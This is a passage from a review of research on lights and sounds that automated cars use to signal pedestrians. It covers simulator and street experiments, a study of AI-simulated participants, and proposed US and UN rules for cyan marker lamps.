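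With several vehicles, the problem is partly the number of messages. Carmakers may use different designs, and some cars will be cruising while others are stopping. When Holländer and co-workers tested cars that each projected their own crosswalk, people started crossing on a signal that covered only half of the road, then stood in the first lane for longer while they waited for the second to clear.

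In a virtual reality study of mixed traffic, Mahadevan and co-workers found that participants were more cautious with vehicles that had no signals, but that some people who had seen a positive signal failed to notice a distracted driver in the next lane.

### Linked signals

If the danger is that pedestrians take one car's signal to apply to the whole road, the cars could share information and give a single message that does apply to the whole road. Colley and colleagues' "omniscient narrator" gave such a message in speech. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a visual version and tested it with 32 people in virtual reality.

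Participants crossed a two-lane road where the car in the near lane always stopped. In the far lane, an automated car stopped, a human driver stopped, or no car stopped. Cars with unlinked signals had a light band that changed as they braked, and each projected a green zebra crossing once it had stopped. With linked signals, only one car projected a crossing, which was red while the far lane was unsafe and turned green when both lanes were safe. An animated Wi-Fi symbol showed that the cars were connected.

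| | No signals | Unlinked signals | Linked signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety, compared with no signals (five-point scale) | – | +0.32 | +0.39 |
| Time until crossing began | 12.8 s | 10.5 s | 12.2 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 40.4 | 33.1 | 37.6 |
| Collisions in 96 crossings | 7 | 10 | 12 |

Both kinds of signal made people feel safer, but neither measurably reduced collisions. The differences in collision counts are small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the signals made crossing more dangerous either. People started to cross significantly sooner with the unlinked signals than with none. The linked signals made no clear difference to when people started to cross, which Tran and colleagues see as a sign of caution.

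All 29 collisions happened in the far lane. Afterwards, participants blamed 13 of them on misjudging distance or time, a problem partly due to the limitations of virtual reality. In ten cases they had assumed the car would stop or slow down for them, and the simulated cars had no emergency braking. Three collisions came from misreading a signal, in each case the unlinked green crossing. One of these participants reported seeing green and going "across the entire street".

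The linked design avoided that misunderstanding but introduced another, because it combined a zebra crossing, which means people can walk, with the color red, which means they should not. Of the 16 people who had received no explanation of linked signals, seven crossed on red as usual, six hesitated or were reluctant to cross, and 11 were unsure what the Wi-Fi symbol meant. The experiment therefore tested this particular design as much as linking in general. A clearer warning about the far lane might have worked better.

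### Proposed remedies

According to Tran and colleagues' review, design guidance increasingly favours cars that announce what they will do over cars that tell pedestrians to cross. The best support for this comes from the two-lane experiment. When the non-yielding cars had no signal, "Braking" misled fewer people than "Walk" did (16% versus 42% for signals in the near lane, and 11% versus 53% for signals in the far lane). However, people waited longer with "Braking" and spent more time looking at the message.

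However, a false signal can mislead people even if it doesn't tell them what to do. In the online experiment by Lau and colleagues, the pulsing band only announced that the vehicle would yield, and people still felt safer when it was wrong. People also acted on the flashed headlights, which gave no explicit instruction either.

A second proposal is to signal when a car is not going to stop. This could help pedestrians see that another car's yielding signal doesn't apply to the whole road. In the multi-lane experiment, it sometimes cut the number of misled people from 19 to 2 and sometimes had almost no effect. Dey's experiment with a light, a bell and a hum offers some further support, because signals could make people less willing to cross in front of a car that slowed without stopping. But pedestrians then have more signals to read, and workload was highest when both lanes had them. Lee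 and colleagues used the same signals for both kinds of braking, so their experiment can't show whether a separate signal for "slowing for traffic" would have prevented the collisions.

Training is the third proposal, and the experiment with linked signals tested it. Half of the participants received an explanation of the system three days beforehand and had to describe it in their own words before they started. Ten of these 16 understood the red crossing as a reminder to be careful, compared with two of the 16 who received no explanation. Eight of the briefed participants still found the colours confusing. The briefed group had 13 collisions and the other group had 16, so any benefit to safety was too small for the experiment to detect.

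Training can also create overtrust. One briefed participant collided with a car after assuming that the unlinked cars were connected too. On a street with many makes of car, people could easily trust one company's signals because another company's had proved reliable.

People seem to learn more effectively from experiencing unreliable signals. Lee and colleagues mention a comparison in which Malaysian drivers, who often encounter misleading turn signals, paid more attention to how other vehicles moved, while British drivers relied heavily on the signals. Participants in the headlight experiment learned a similar lesson within 90 trials, but most collisions happened before they had learned it.

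## Test-track and street experiments

In experiments with real cars, pedestrians see the car at its true size and speed, sunlight can wash out its lights, the street is noisy, and anyone who misjudges the car could get hurt. Researchers keep the risk of injury small, and the cars mostly travelled at 30 km/h or less. The street evidence is therefore largely about slow traffic, whereas many simulated cars approached at 50 km/h.

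### How researchers hide the driver

Few researchers have a car that can drive itself near pedestrians, so most use the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a person secretly drives a car that appears to drive itself. Moore, Currano and Sirkin (2020), in *Sound Decisions*, dressed the driver of a Toyota Prius in a costume made from a car seat cover to make the seat look empty. They also fitted fake sensors and labelled the car a driverless vehicle. Habibovic and colleagues used a right-hand-drive Volvo in Sweden, hid its steering wheel and put a dummy one on the left, where a second person sat reading a newspaper. For *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021), researchers in Japan reversed this arrangement with a left-hand-drive car. Mirror film hid the driver, who kept to 8 km/h or less in a closed car park.

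The deception usually works. All 33 of Habibovic's participants believed that the car was driving itself. However, Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth (2022), in *Pedestrians’ Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles*, had to exclude three of their 21 participants because those three learned of the hidden driver.

A hidden driver also makes an experiment less precise. Someone has to brake at the right spot and often switch on the signal by hand, so no two approaches are identical. Participants also must not see into the car, so at one of Habibovic's two sites they had to turn their backs before it came too close.

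### A zebra crossing and a parking garage

Habibovic and colleagues ran two early experiments with their windscreen light strip. In the first, nine people stood at the kerb of a dead-end street, imagined a zebra crossing, and said whether they would cross before the car stopped. One said yes without the signals, and three said yes with them. Eight noticed the strip on the first approach but could not work out what it meant until the researchers explained it. Several thought the slow pulse for "I'm waiting" added nothing or was hard to see, so the researchers dropped it.

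In the second experiment, 24 people walked across a lane in a parking garage, where the car drove at about 12 km/h. They had already encountered the car several times and seen a demonstration of the signals. The table shows their median ratings of perceived safety, from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe).

| Vehicle | Approaching | Standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional car, driver looks at the pedestrian | 5 | 5 |
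| Automated car with signals | 5 | 5 |
| Automated car without signals | 3 | 4 |

The signals restored perceived safety to the level of an ordinary encounter. When the car passed before the pedestrian reached the lane, the three conditions did not differ significantly.

Participants compared an attentive driver with someone in the driver's seat who had a newspaper and was ignoring the road. That may be more unsettling than an empty seat, so the signals may have had to offset more unease than they would on a car with nobody at the wheel.

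### Three light signals in Munich

For *Go Ahead, Please!* (2022), researchers at the Technical University of Munich tested 30 people, mostly students, on a university road with other traffic. The participants thought they were testing the accuracy of GPS tracking. As they walked a set route, an apparently driverless BMW approached at 20 km/h and stopped for them 12 times.

The car had a cyan light band around it. On some approaches, the whole band pulsed slowly to show the car was yielding. On others, a short segment lit up near the pedestrian and followed them to show the car had detected them. A third design combined the pulsing band with a lamp in the windscreen that pointed at the pedestrian.

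| Signal | Time until crossing began | Perceived safety (1 to 5) | Satisfaction (-2 to +2) | Found it the most / least understandable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 s | – | – | – |
| Pulsing band | 1.41 s | 4.24 | 1.16 | 13 / 6 |
| Following segment | 1.71 s | 4.28 | 1.04 | 13 / 10 |
| Pulsing band and lamp | 1.54 s | 3.90 | 0.78 | 3 / 11 |

People set off significantly sooner with the pulsing band, with or without the lamp, than with no signal. The segment that followed the pedestrian did not have a significant effect, perhaps because people who know that a car has detected them still have to work out whether it will stop. The three signals did not differ significantly in how soon people set off, perceived safety or satisfaction.

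Adding the lamp to the pulsing band brought no measurable benefit. Only 13 participants noticed the lamp, and three of them mistook it for a camera. Most participants therefore saw the "combined" signal as the pulsing band alone.

The signal came on as the car began to brake, 7 metres from the pedestrian, so it gave no advance notice of braking. If the reported distances are right, the car stopped about 1.1 seconds later, 4 metres from the pedestrian. On that timing, people set off about 0.3 seconds after the stop with the pulsing band and 1.2 seconds after it without a signal. The band may therefore have helped mainly by reassuring them that the car would stay stopped. However, the distances imply abrupt braking of about 5 m/s², so they may be only approximate.

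The ratings can't show whether the signals made people feel safer, because nobody rated the car without a signal. Participants also gave their ratings after the researchers had explained all three designs. In interviews, 21 of 29 people said they had always felt adequately informed about what the car would do next. Sixteen people gave its braking as a reason, and 11 gave the signals.

The timing result is based on fewer people than the study recruited; the reported statistics imply 23. The researchers could use data from only one of the two places where participants met the car. The paper also summarises two earlier test-track experiments with the same family of signals, which give less reason to expect a time saving. In one, also by the Munich university, crossing times did not differ significantly between designs. In the other, at a Fiat research centre in Turin, the signals did not seem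 to affect crossing decisions, although the following segment made people more comfortable.

### Three sessions in five days

Most participants in these experiments encounter a signal for less than an hour. Joisten and colleagues tested the same participants in three sessions over five days, with 24 vehicle approaches in each. After exclusions and one dropout, 17 people aged 21 to 26 remained in the analysis. They stood beside a shared space and held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross, but did not cross.

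Each session began with four approaches by a conventional car with a visible driver. In the other 20 approaches, the same car appeared to drive itself and had a light band on the roof. For seven participants, the band showed only that the car was automated. For the other ten, it also lit up on the side nearest them to show that the car had detected them, and pulsed when the car was yielding. The table gives the average share of the approach, from 40 metres to 2 metres away, during which participants felt safe.

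| Car and behaviour | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, yields | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| Conventional, yields | 70% | 80% | 84% |
| Automated, drives on | 49% | 47% | 49% |
| Conventional, drives on | 46% | 47% | 48% |

The researchers conclude that signals make people feel safer at close range as they gain experience. Their graphs show that by the third session, everyone who saw the fuller signal felt safe on every approach once the yielding car was within 10 metres. Among those who saw only the status light, the share who felt safe still dipped when the car was about 5 metres away.

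The type of signal had no statistically significant effect on the overall scores. Scores rose for both cars, but only the rise for the conventional car, which had no signal, was significant. Practice with the task may therefore explain much of the change. No group saw the automated car without a light, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a signal from the effect of getting used to the car.

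The results for cars that drove on are more reassuring. About half of the participants felt safe when the car was 20 metres away, and none did within 10 metres. Three days of accurate signals did not make them feel safer in front of these cars. However, no car falsely signalled that it would yield, so the experiment did not test the situation where overtrust would be most dangerous.

### A signal with gentle or harder braking

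In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2024) used a car that drove itself at a real crosswalk on the University of Alcalá campus in Spain. A backup driver sat behind the wheel and a supervisor sat in the back, but participants knew that neither was driving. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), the researchers add that the sun visor hid the backup driver. They also object to experiments in which pedestrians never step into the road, because these remove the exposure to risk. Their 32 participants, whose average age was about 40, walked across to a central island.

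The car approached at 30 km/h and began to brake either 40 metres before its stopping point, at 0.86 m/s², or 20 metres before it, at 1.73 m/s². The later braking, labelled "aggressive" in the paper, is gentler than the braking in many laboratory experiments. A light strip on the bumper either stayed off, or glowed red while the car cruised and turned green once it began to brake. Participants knew that green meant the car had detected something and was responding.

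After each approach, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that the car would yield. The averages in the table are calculated from the paper's counts of answers.

| Braking | Confidence without signal | Confidence with signal | Effect of the signal on crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, from 40 m | 5.25 | 6.16 | People entered the lane while the car was farther away |
| Harder, from 20 m | 4.69 | 5.31 | No significant difference |

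The signal increased pedestrians' confidence whether the car braked early and gently or late, but it led them to cross earlier only when the car braked gently. They were about as confident in a car that braked late with a signal as in one that braked early without one, but they crossed earlier in front of the car that braked early.

Izquierdo and colleagues infer that the risk people perceive in a car's motion influences them more than its light does. The timing of the light may also have contributed to the lack of earlier crossings. When the car braked late, it showed red for another 20 metres, or 2.4 seconds at 30 km/h, which gave people a reason to wait. Waiting for a car that brakes late is sensible, so this result does not necessarily mean the signal failed.

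After the experiment, 24 of the 32 participants were more confident about meeting an automated vehicle as a pedestrian, and one was less confident. All of them had also ridden in the car, and it had stopped on every approach but the first, so the overall increase in confidence can't be attributed to the signal alone.

### Sound in real traffic

Moore and colleagues tested a hum that changed with the car's speed. They first played 14 synthetic chords to people online, who rated how well each one suited a car. The average ratings did not differ significantly, and the ratings for every chord spanned the full nine-point scale. In a second survey, people compared the seven best-rated chords in pairs and preferred a simple one made of the notes F, C and F.

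The researchers played this chord through a speaker under the bonnet of their apparently driverless Prius, and its pitch fell as the car slowed for a crosswalk. In interviews after the encounter, pedestrians rated the interaction more highly, and found it clearer that the car would yield, when it played the chord than when it had no added sound.

This hum used much the same notes as one that many participants disliked or found difficult in the laboratory experiment by Dey, Senan and colleagues. Those participants could compare their hum with a bell and a light, whereas the street experiment compared this one with a nearly silent car. The street result therefore doesn't show that the falling pitch conveyed the message. The encounter might have improved just because pedestrians could hear the car, and a hum with a constant pitch would have tested this.

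Pelikan and Jung tried humming, jingles and bells on automated buses and found that humming is not enough in real traffic. A sound also has to direct people's attention to the road. Moore and colleagues recount that Jaguar abandoned early sounds inspired by science-fiction spacecraft because pedestrians looked up at the sky.

Street tests that combine visual and sound signals are rare. Rouchitsas and Alm (2019), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication*, describe one in which an automated car carried boards with text and a symbol, together with the sounds of a pedestrian crossing. Passers-by were more confident about crossing when the signals meant go, and more hesitant when they meant stop, than when the car had no signal. The boards and sounds always appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

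### Do laboratories exaggerate the benefit?

Rouchitsas and Alm's review sorted 20 experiments by realism. Five used a physical signal on a real vehicle, eight used screens and seven used virtual reality. Signals helped more consistently on screens and in virtual reality than on the street. In a street experiment by Clamann and co-workers, for example, a display on the car did not change how quickly people decided to cross, and only 12% said it had influenced them. In a car park in Chemnitz, most passers-by felt safer with a human driver than with an automated car, with or without a light signal, and they did not understand the lights.

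The reviewers suggest that unfamiliar technology and real danger made people wary on the street, while people at home or in a laboratory felt secure. But the passers-by in Chemnitz had also received no explanation of the lights. The signals had clear benefits in Habibovic's garage study and at the Spanish crosswalk, where participants had learned what they meant. Some of the apparent difference between street and laboratory results may therefore be due to whether people knew the signals.

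The review predates the Munich and Spanish experiments, in which the gains were about as large as in simulated traffic.

| Experiment | Setting | Without signal | With signal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, changing light | Online video | 4.62 out of 7 | 5.52 | 0.90 |
| Wilbrink and Oehl, light band | Virtual reality | 4.40 out of 7 | 5.25 | 0.85 |
| Izquierdo and colleagues, gentle braking | Real crosswalk | 5.25 out of 7 | 6.16 | 0.91 |
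| Izquierdo and colleagues, harder braking | Real crosswalk | 4.69 out of 7 | 5.31 | 0.62 |
| Xu and colleagues, light strip | Virtual reality | 7.10 s | 6.36 s | 0.74 s |
| *Go Ahead, Please!*, pulsing band | University road | 2.30 s | 1.41 s | 0.89 s |

The match is only rough because Izquierdo's participants rated their confidence that the car would yield, while the others in the upper rows rated perceived safety. The two crossing times were also measured from different moments, and the cars, signals and braking varied.

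A fairer comparison changes only the setting. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) compared how 18 people behaved at the real Alcalá crosswalk and in a virtual reality copy of the crosswalk, car and light strip. The car's two braking patterns were almost the same as in Izquierdo's experiment, but the light turned green only after the car had covered 30% of its braking distance, 0.8 to 1.6 seconds after braking began.

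Without the signal, people let the car come closer before deciding to cross in virtual reality than at the real crosswalk. They also felt less safe in virtual reality, most clearly when the car braked gently. With the signal, neither difference was significant. When the car braked harder, the signal made people in virtual reality decide to cross while the car was farther away, but it did not have this effect at the real crosswalk.

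These results suggest that virtual reality can exaggerate the benefit of a signal by making the car without one harder to trust. People may find it harder to see a simulated car slowing down, so they depend more on its light. Fifteen of the 18 participants had used a virtual-reality headset at most once, and some did not hear the simulated engine. Participants also looked at the simulated car for longer while crossing, with or without the signal, which the researchers take as a sign of caution and curiosity.

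The evidence for this explanation is thin. The group was small, and the study comes from the same laboratory as Izquierdo's, so the two are not independent. Martín Serrano and colleagues combine several measures and report more than 99% "certainty" that people were more cautious in virtual reality without the signal. Their method assumes that the measures are independent, but a person who waits longer will usually let the car come closer, so this figure is too high. Earlier researchers worried instead that virtual reality makes pedestrians too bold. Until more experiments compare the two settings directly, nobody can correct laboratory results by a fixed amount.

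### Simulated participants

*Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could preview the results of field studies, which are expensive. The researchers first ran a field study in Japan, in which 20 people (average age 28) crossed in front of a real self-driving car. The car either stopped or drove past, and it showed a red or green light strip, a pair of animated eyes or no signal.

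Two weeks earlier, the participants had answered questions about their background, personality and views on automated vehicles. The researchers turned each participant's answers into a description of a person, then had a vision-language model, an AI model that processes both images and text, play that person. Each simulated participant watched the car approach in one-second video clips and decided after each clip whether to move. If the simulated participant moved forward, the next clip showed the view from 0.8 metres closer to the road.

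| Measure | People | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Time until crossing began | 5.07 s | 5.25 s |
| Trust in the car (1 to 5) | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| Helpfulness of the signals (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.25 |
| Confidence in the decision (1 to 5) | 3.50 | 4.53 |
| How genuine their own behaviour was (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 5.00 |

The simulated participants matched people well on average crossing time and trust, but their confidence was much too high. Their crossing times varied less than half as much as people's (a standard deviation of 0.72 seconds, compared with 1.67). The close averages are less impressive because everyone faced the same eight-second approach, which limited how far the averages could differ.

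The simulated and human participants also differed significantly in how they responded to whether the car stopped, which the overall averages do not show. With the light strip, the simulated participants tended to wait more often when the car was stopping than when it was driving past, the reverse of what a pedestrian should do. Their crossing times also differed significantly from those of the human participants when the car stopped and the animated eyes looked at the pedestrian. When Gui and colleagues analysed both groups together, the type of signal had no significant effect on crossing time.

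In their written answers, the simulated participants gave the usual meanings of the light and the eyes and recognised that bright sunlight could make the strip hard to see, but they missed the less common interpretations. Three human participants had been unsure whether the green light was meant for them or described the car, and two thought the eyes showed which way the car would turn. Either misunderstanding could lead a pedestrian to step out at the wrong moment, so a designer who relied on the simulated answers would have overlooked some of the most important problems.

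## Signals on vehicles in service and the rules for them

Most of the signals in the experiments indicated that a car was about to yield. Regulators in the United States and at the United Nations are writing rules for a simpler light that shows only that a car is driving itself, not whether it will stop. Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, also have lights meant for passengers rather than pedestrians.

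### Lights that help passengers find their car

When several identical robotaxis wait on one street, each passenger has to work out which one to get into. Waymo displays the passenger's initials on top of the car. Tesla designed its Cybercab with a front light strip that matches a colour in the passenger's app. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described both systems in *特斯拉Cybercab车头RGB灯带可显示不同颜色，避免乘客上错车* (2026), a few days before Tesla planned to open Cybercab rides to the public in Austin, Texas. It noted that colour alone won't help passengers who are colour-blind or have low vision, and expected Tesla to offer them other ways to identify the car.

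Neither system shows pedestrians whether the car will yield. But many researchers have used a coloured strip on the front of a car to signal yielding, so people could confuse the two uses. If a passenger's colour were green, someone at the kerb might take the strip as permission to cross. The risk would be greatest if the strip lit up while the car was approaching the pickup point, which is when a waiting passenger would find it most useful. Tesla could reduce the risk by leaving out green and cyan, or by lighting the strip only once the car has stopped.

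The idea of signalling to pedestrians is older than these services. Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), a patent that Waymo now owns, describes a car that detects a person about to cross, decides how to respond, and announces its decision with a sign, lights or a loudspeaker. Waymo may not use this system. Robotaxis with pickup signals may also have separate signals for pedestrians.

### The US proposal for cyan lamps

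On 23 October 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed letting carmakers fit cyan "marker lamps" to automated vehicles. The lamps could be on only while the automated system is driving and nobody on board is expected to watch the road, so a car that steers itself under a driver's supervision couldn't use them.

Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that a vehicle could have four to eight lamps, with one or two on each of its four sides. Each lamp would be at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground and visually separate from the other lights. A single front or rear lamp would sit on the vehicle's centreline, while paired lamps would have to be at the same height and evenly spaced. The lamps would shine steadily and all switch on and off together.

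The lamps would be optional. O'Neill (2026), in *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars*, describes this as an "if equipped" standard, which applies only to carmakers that choose to fit the lamps. According to Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026), NHTSA wants to help the police and other road users recognise automated vehicles, and to prevent a patchwork of different lights that could confuse or distract drivers.

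NHTSA has not estimated how much the lamps would improve safety and says it has too little information to require them on all automated vehicles, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026). This lack of information is a reasonable basis for making the lamps optional, but it also means the proposal is not evidence that they help pedestrians. The public had until 25 November to comment. Proposals of this kind often take several months or longer to become final.

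The proposal could also affect yielding signals. According to Potter, carmakers could not add cyan lights beyond the specified arrangement. The band that Colley, Kopp and colleagues tested was cyan, covered all four sides of the car and pulsed when the car yielded, so it would break the proposed rules on both arrangement and steady light. A carmaker that wanted a yielding signal would probably need another colour, but red, amber and white already have uses on cars, and green leaves pedestrians unsure whether they or the car may go.

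If some companies pulsed cyan lamps to show that a vehicle was yielding and others used cyan only to mark a vehicle as automated, a pedestrian who had learned one meaning could misread the other signal. Reserving steady cyan for automated status would prevent this, provided that pedestrians learn what it means.

### The draft UN regulation

Many countries outside the United States base their vehicle standards on UN regulations. A UN task force has been working on a separate regulation for marker lamps, with drafts from GTB, an international group of vehicle-lighting experts. GTB's 7 September draft, *ADS marker lamps* (2026), covers lamps for automated driving systems (ADS) on cars, buses, lorries, trailers and some light vehicles. It sets rules for approving the lamps and for their installation on vehicles that have them, and tentatively states that countries could still prohibit their use.

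The table compares the US proposal with the UN drafts. The UN figures for height and brightness come from GTB's draft specifications of 1 June, and the details may still change.

| | US proposal | UN drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Must vehicles have the lamps? | No | Required in the June draft; the September draft covers vehicles that have them |
| Colour | Cyan | Blue-green, also called turquoise |
| Position | Front, rear and both sides | Front and rear, with side lamps required on some vehicles |
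| Minimum height | 38 cm | 25 cm |
| Front lamp by day | – | 50 to 300 candela |
| Front lamp at night | – | 10 to 125 candela |
| Switching | Automatic system driving, nobody expected to watch the road | Automatic, with no manual switch |

Because the permitted range of brightness is wide, a pedestrian might notice one lamp much sooner than another even if both meet the daytime limits. The light reaching the eye falls with the square of the distance, so a 300-candela lamp 49 metres away delivers about as much light as a 50-candela lamp 20 metres away. Lamp size, sunlight and the car's other lights would also affect how soon a pedestrian notices a lamp.

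The UN and US proposals also differ on turn signals. UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a proposal to the UN task force, would let a marker lamp share a position with a turn signal and turn off on that side while the signal is flashing. The US proposal would keep marker lamps separate from other lights and switch them all on and off together. Under the UN version, a pedestrian on the side the car is turning toward might see no marker lamp, even though the car is still driving itself.

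UNECE's *TF AVSR* (2025) records support from France, Japan and a European suppliers' association for lamps that pedestrians as well as the police can see from every direction. At a later lighting session, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises vehicle regulations, Japan wanted to finish the draft without delay in October 2026, but the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about turquoise as the colour and suggested consulting the UN's road-safety body. The session's chair asked the task force to prepare an official document for the next meeting.

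One possible problem with turquoise is that pedestrians may respond to it as they do to green, as people in online experiments did with cyan. UNECE's *ADS vehicle marker lamps* (2025) records that Japan surveyed drivers in four countries about the need for marker lamps. A survey of drivers wouldn't settle how pedestrians respond to turquoise, because pedestrians use the light for a different decision.

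Countries may also end up with different rules. An earlier set of UN recommendations let each country require, allow or forbid external lights that identify automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs notes that OICA, the international carmakers' association, objected to this. One version of the draft regulation would have the lamps come on automatically only in countries that require them and stay off where they are prohibited. A car driving itself across a border could therefore turn its lamps off, and someone who had learned at home to recognise automated cars by their lamps could mistake it for a car with a human driver.

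### Mercedes-Benz and China

Mercedes-Benz tested turquoise lamps in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025 on cars with Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. A Level 3 system can drive under limited conditions while the person in the driver's seat looks away, but that person must take over when the system issues an alert. An onlooker may therefore see someone at the wheel watching a film. The lamp shows that the system is driving, which could matter to a police officer and to a pedestrian trying to make eye contact.

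Mercedes-Benz also asked its customers about the lamps. *ADS Marker Lamps* reports high interest and positive feedback, and argues that drivers and traffic authorities would benefit. But people buying a self-driving car have different concerns from pedestrians crossing in front of it. A customer might like the lamp because it makes the car's legal status clear, even if pedestrians don't notice it. These studies show that customers want the lamps, but they didn't measure whether pedestrians feel safer or cross more safely.

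China has been working on similar identification lights. GlobalAutoRegs, reporting from a UN demonstration of the lamps, says a Chinese draft standard used the blue-green colour recommended by SAE International, the engineering body whose guidance also informed the US proposal. SAE first issued its guidance in 2019 and revised it in December 2025, according to its *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025). If all the final rules keep this colour, it would be easier for pedestrians to recognise automated cars from different countries.

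### What a steady lamp can and cannot tell a pedestrian

A marker lamp gives a status message, while most experiments tested intention messages. Pedestrians can't use the lamp to tell yielding cars from those that will drive on, because it is lit on both.

A lamp that marks a car as automated may still affect what a pedestrian expects. Suppose one car in five is automated, and that automated cars yield in 90% of encounters while human drivers yield in 50%. A pedestrian who can't tell them apart should expect 58% of cars to yield (0.2 × 90% plus 0.8 × 50%). If every automated car has a marker lamp, the pedestrian can expect 90% of the cars with a lamp to yield and 50% of the others. But the lamp looks the same in the one encounter in ten when an automated car doesn't yield, so stepping out because of the lamp alone would be dangerous in those encounters.

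If lamps were optional, a lit lamp would still identify an automated car, but a car without a lit lamp could also be driving itself. If only half of the automated cars in this example had lamps, this would be true of about one in nine such cars. A pedestrian who wanted eye contact would therefore still have to look into the car.

The few experiments that included a steady light gave mixed results. In the German virtual-reality experiment, the light had no significant effect on crossing decisions. In one experiment by Lau, Jipp and Oehl, participants felt less safe with a steady light than with no light when vehicles yielded, but in their other experiment, participants felt safer with the light when a car kept going.

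In that second experiment, a steady light on the car raised perceived safety about two thirds as much as a falsely pulsing light did, but raised willingness to cross only about a fifth as much. The steady light seems to have affected how safe people felt more than whether they would cross.

The safety ratings may conflict partly because participants had learned that a pulse meant yielding, and so took a steady light to mean that the vehicle would keep moving. The steady light would then seem wrong on a vehicle that stopped and right on one that didn't, and the safety ratings partly reflected approval of the vehicle's behaviour. But this can't be the whole explanation, because that reading of the light should have made participants less willing to cross, and they became slightly more willing.

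The lights in these experiments also don't closely match the lamps regulators are considering. Participants saw long bands rather than a few small lamps, and most saw other lights that changed when the vehicle yielded. Joisten and colleagues showed one group only a status light, but they had no unlit automated car for comparison. A better test would show some pedestrians a car with ordinary-sized marker lamps and others the same car without them, and would show neither group a pulsing signal. It should include cars that do not stop, because it would be harmful if the lamps made pedestrians feel safer in front of those cars.

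The result could change over time as people learn. If they find that cars with marker lamps nearly always stop, they may start to treat the lamp as a yielding signal, though it wasn't designed as one. Xu and colleagues' participants may have learned such a rule from the cyan lamp on the windscreen. On a street, the rule would usually work, but it would fail when the car hadn't detected the pedestrian.

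### The case for marking automated vehicles

The German motoring association ADAC wants automated vehicles in mixed traffic to have marker lamps that are visible from every side. In *Marker Lights for Automated Driving*, it argues that people could then adapt to the vehicle and watch for other kinds of communication from it. It also wants all the lamps to share one colour and shape that are clearly distinct from those of existing lights. The German carmakers' association, Verband der Automobilindustrie, lists a worldwide UN rule on marker lamps among its lobbying aims in *Einführung einer neuen UN-Regelung zu ADS Marker Lamps* (2024).

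The argument from adaptation is strongest for cars with someone in the driver's seat. A glance from that person may reassure a pedestrian, but it means nothing if the system is driving. The marker lamp would correct this false impression without indicating whether the car will stop. It would help less with an empty car, because pedestrians can already see that nobody is driving, at least up close and in good light.

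Reliable marker lamps could also help people learn from repeated encounters how automated cars behave. Someone who can't tell which cars are automated can't attribute an unexpected stop or a slow start to the driving system. But automated cars from different companies may brake differently, so what people learn from one fleet could mislead them about another.

According to the September proposal to the UN task force, the lamps would also help with social acceptance, traffic enforcement and the passage of emergency vehicles, which have little to do with crossing. A police officer, for example, may need to know whether the person behind the wheel is legally allowed to look away from the road. Evidence that pedestrians gain nothing from the lamps would therefore weaken the case for them, but these other benefits could still justify them.

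### The case against marking

UNECE's *UN R48*, an industry position paper to the UN, says that nobody has demonstrated a net safety benefit from marker lamps in real traffic. The industry does not want the lamps to be mandatory. This does not conflict with the German association's wish for a common standard, because a standard can specify the lamp's colour and position without requiring every car to have one.

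The paper also warns that marking could attract attacks. A lamp on a lorry could show thieves that nobody is guarding the cargo, and a lamp on a car could draw attention to a child travelling without an adult. Marking could also make automated vehicles easier targets for people who are angry about them. These risks are plausible, but a robotaxi with large sensors or an empty driver's seat is easy to recognise without a lamp. Marking would reveal more about a Level 3 car that otherwise looks ordinary.

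Another concern in the paper is that lamps could be faked or hacked. A human driver could fit cyan lamps to an ordinary car, perhaps to use a phone without attracting police attention. Pedestrians who expected automated cars to yield more reliably would then wrongly trust that car. An attacker could also turn off the lamps on a car that was driving itself. Standard lamps don't prevent either problem, and a false lamp can do more harm when people have more confidence in the signal.

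Some vehicles may not need marking. BSI's *Road vehicles ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles* assumes that vehicles built only for driverless operation will be easy to recognise by their unique design. That seems reasonable for a vehicle with no steering wheel and an unusual shape, but not for a converted passenger car. Even an unusual vehicle can be hard to identify at night or from far away.

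For pedestrians deciding whether to cross, there is a stronger case for an accurate yielding signal than for a lamp that marks the car as automated. A marker lamp might correct a mistaken belief that a human is driving, but the pedestrian still has to judge the car's speed and distance. The lamp's main advantage is that it only has to show whether the automated system is on, whereas a signal that the car is yielding to someone depends on detecting that person and planning correctly.

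### How vehicles in service could settle the question

Neither NHTSA's proposal nor the industry paper includes a measurement of safety effects, and customer feedback from Mercedes-Benz cannot substitute for one. It is therefore unknown whether marker lamps would make pedestrians wait longer, cross with smaller margins or do nothing differently. The same problem applies to pickup lights, since passengers could find them useful even if people crossing the street misunderstand them.

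Comparing crashes between companies with and without lamps would be a poor test of the lamps' effect. The companies' cars may drive differently, operate in different cities and meet different numbers of pedestrians. Collisions are also too rare to reveal a small effect quickly. Complaints would be easier to collect, but people who didn't notice a lamp are unlikely to complain about it.

A robotaxi company could test the lamps more fairly by switching them on at random for some cars on some days. The cars' sensors could record each car's distance and speed when a pedestrian stepped out, and how hard it had to brake. Surveys of people on the same streets could measure perceived safety. If people felt safer on the days with lamps but stepped out with shorter margins, that would suggest the lamps had made them too confident.

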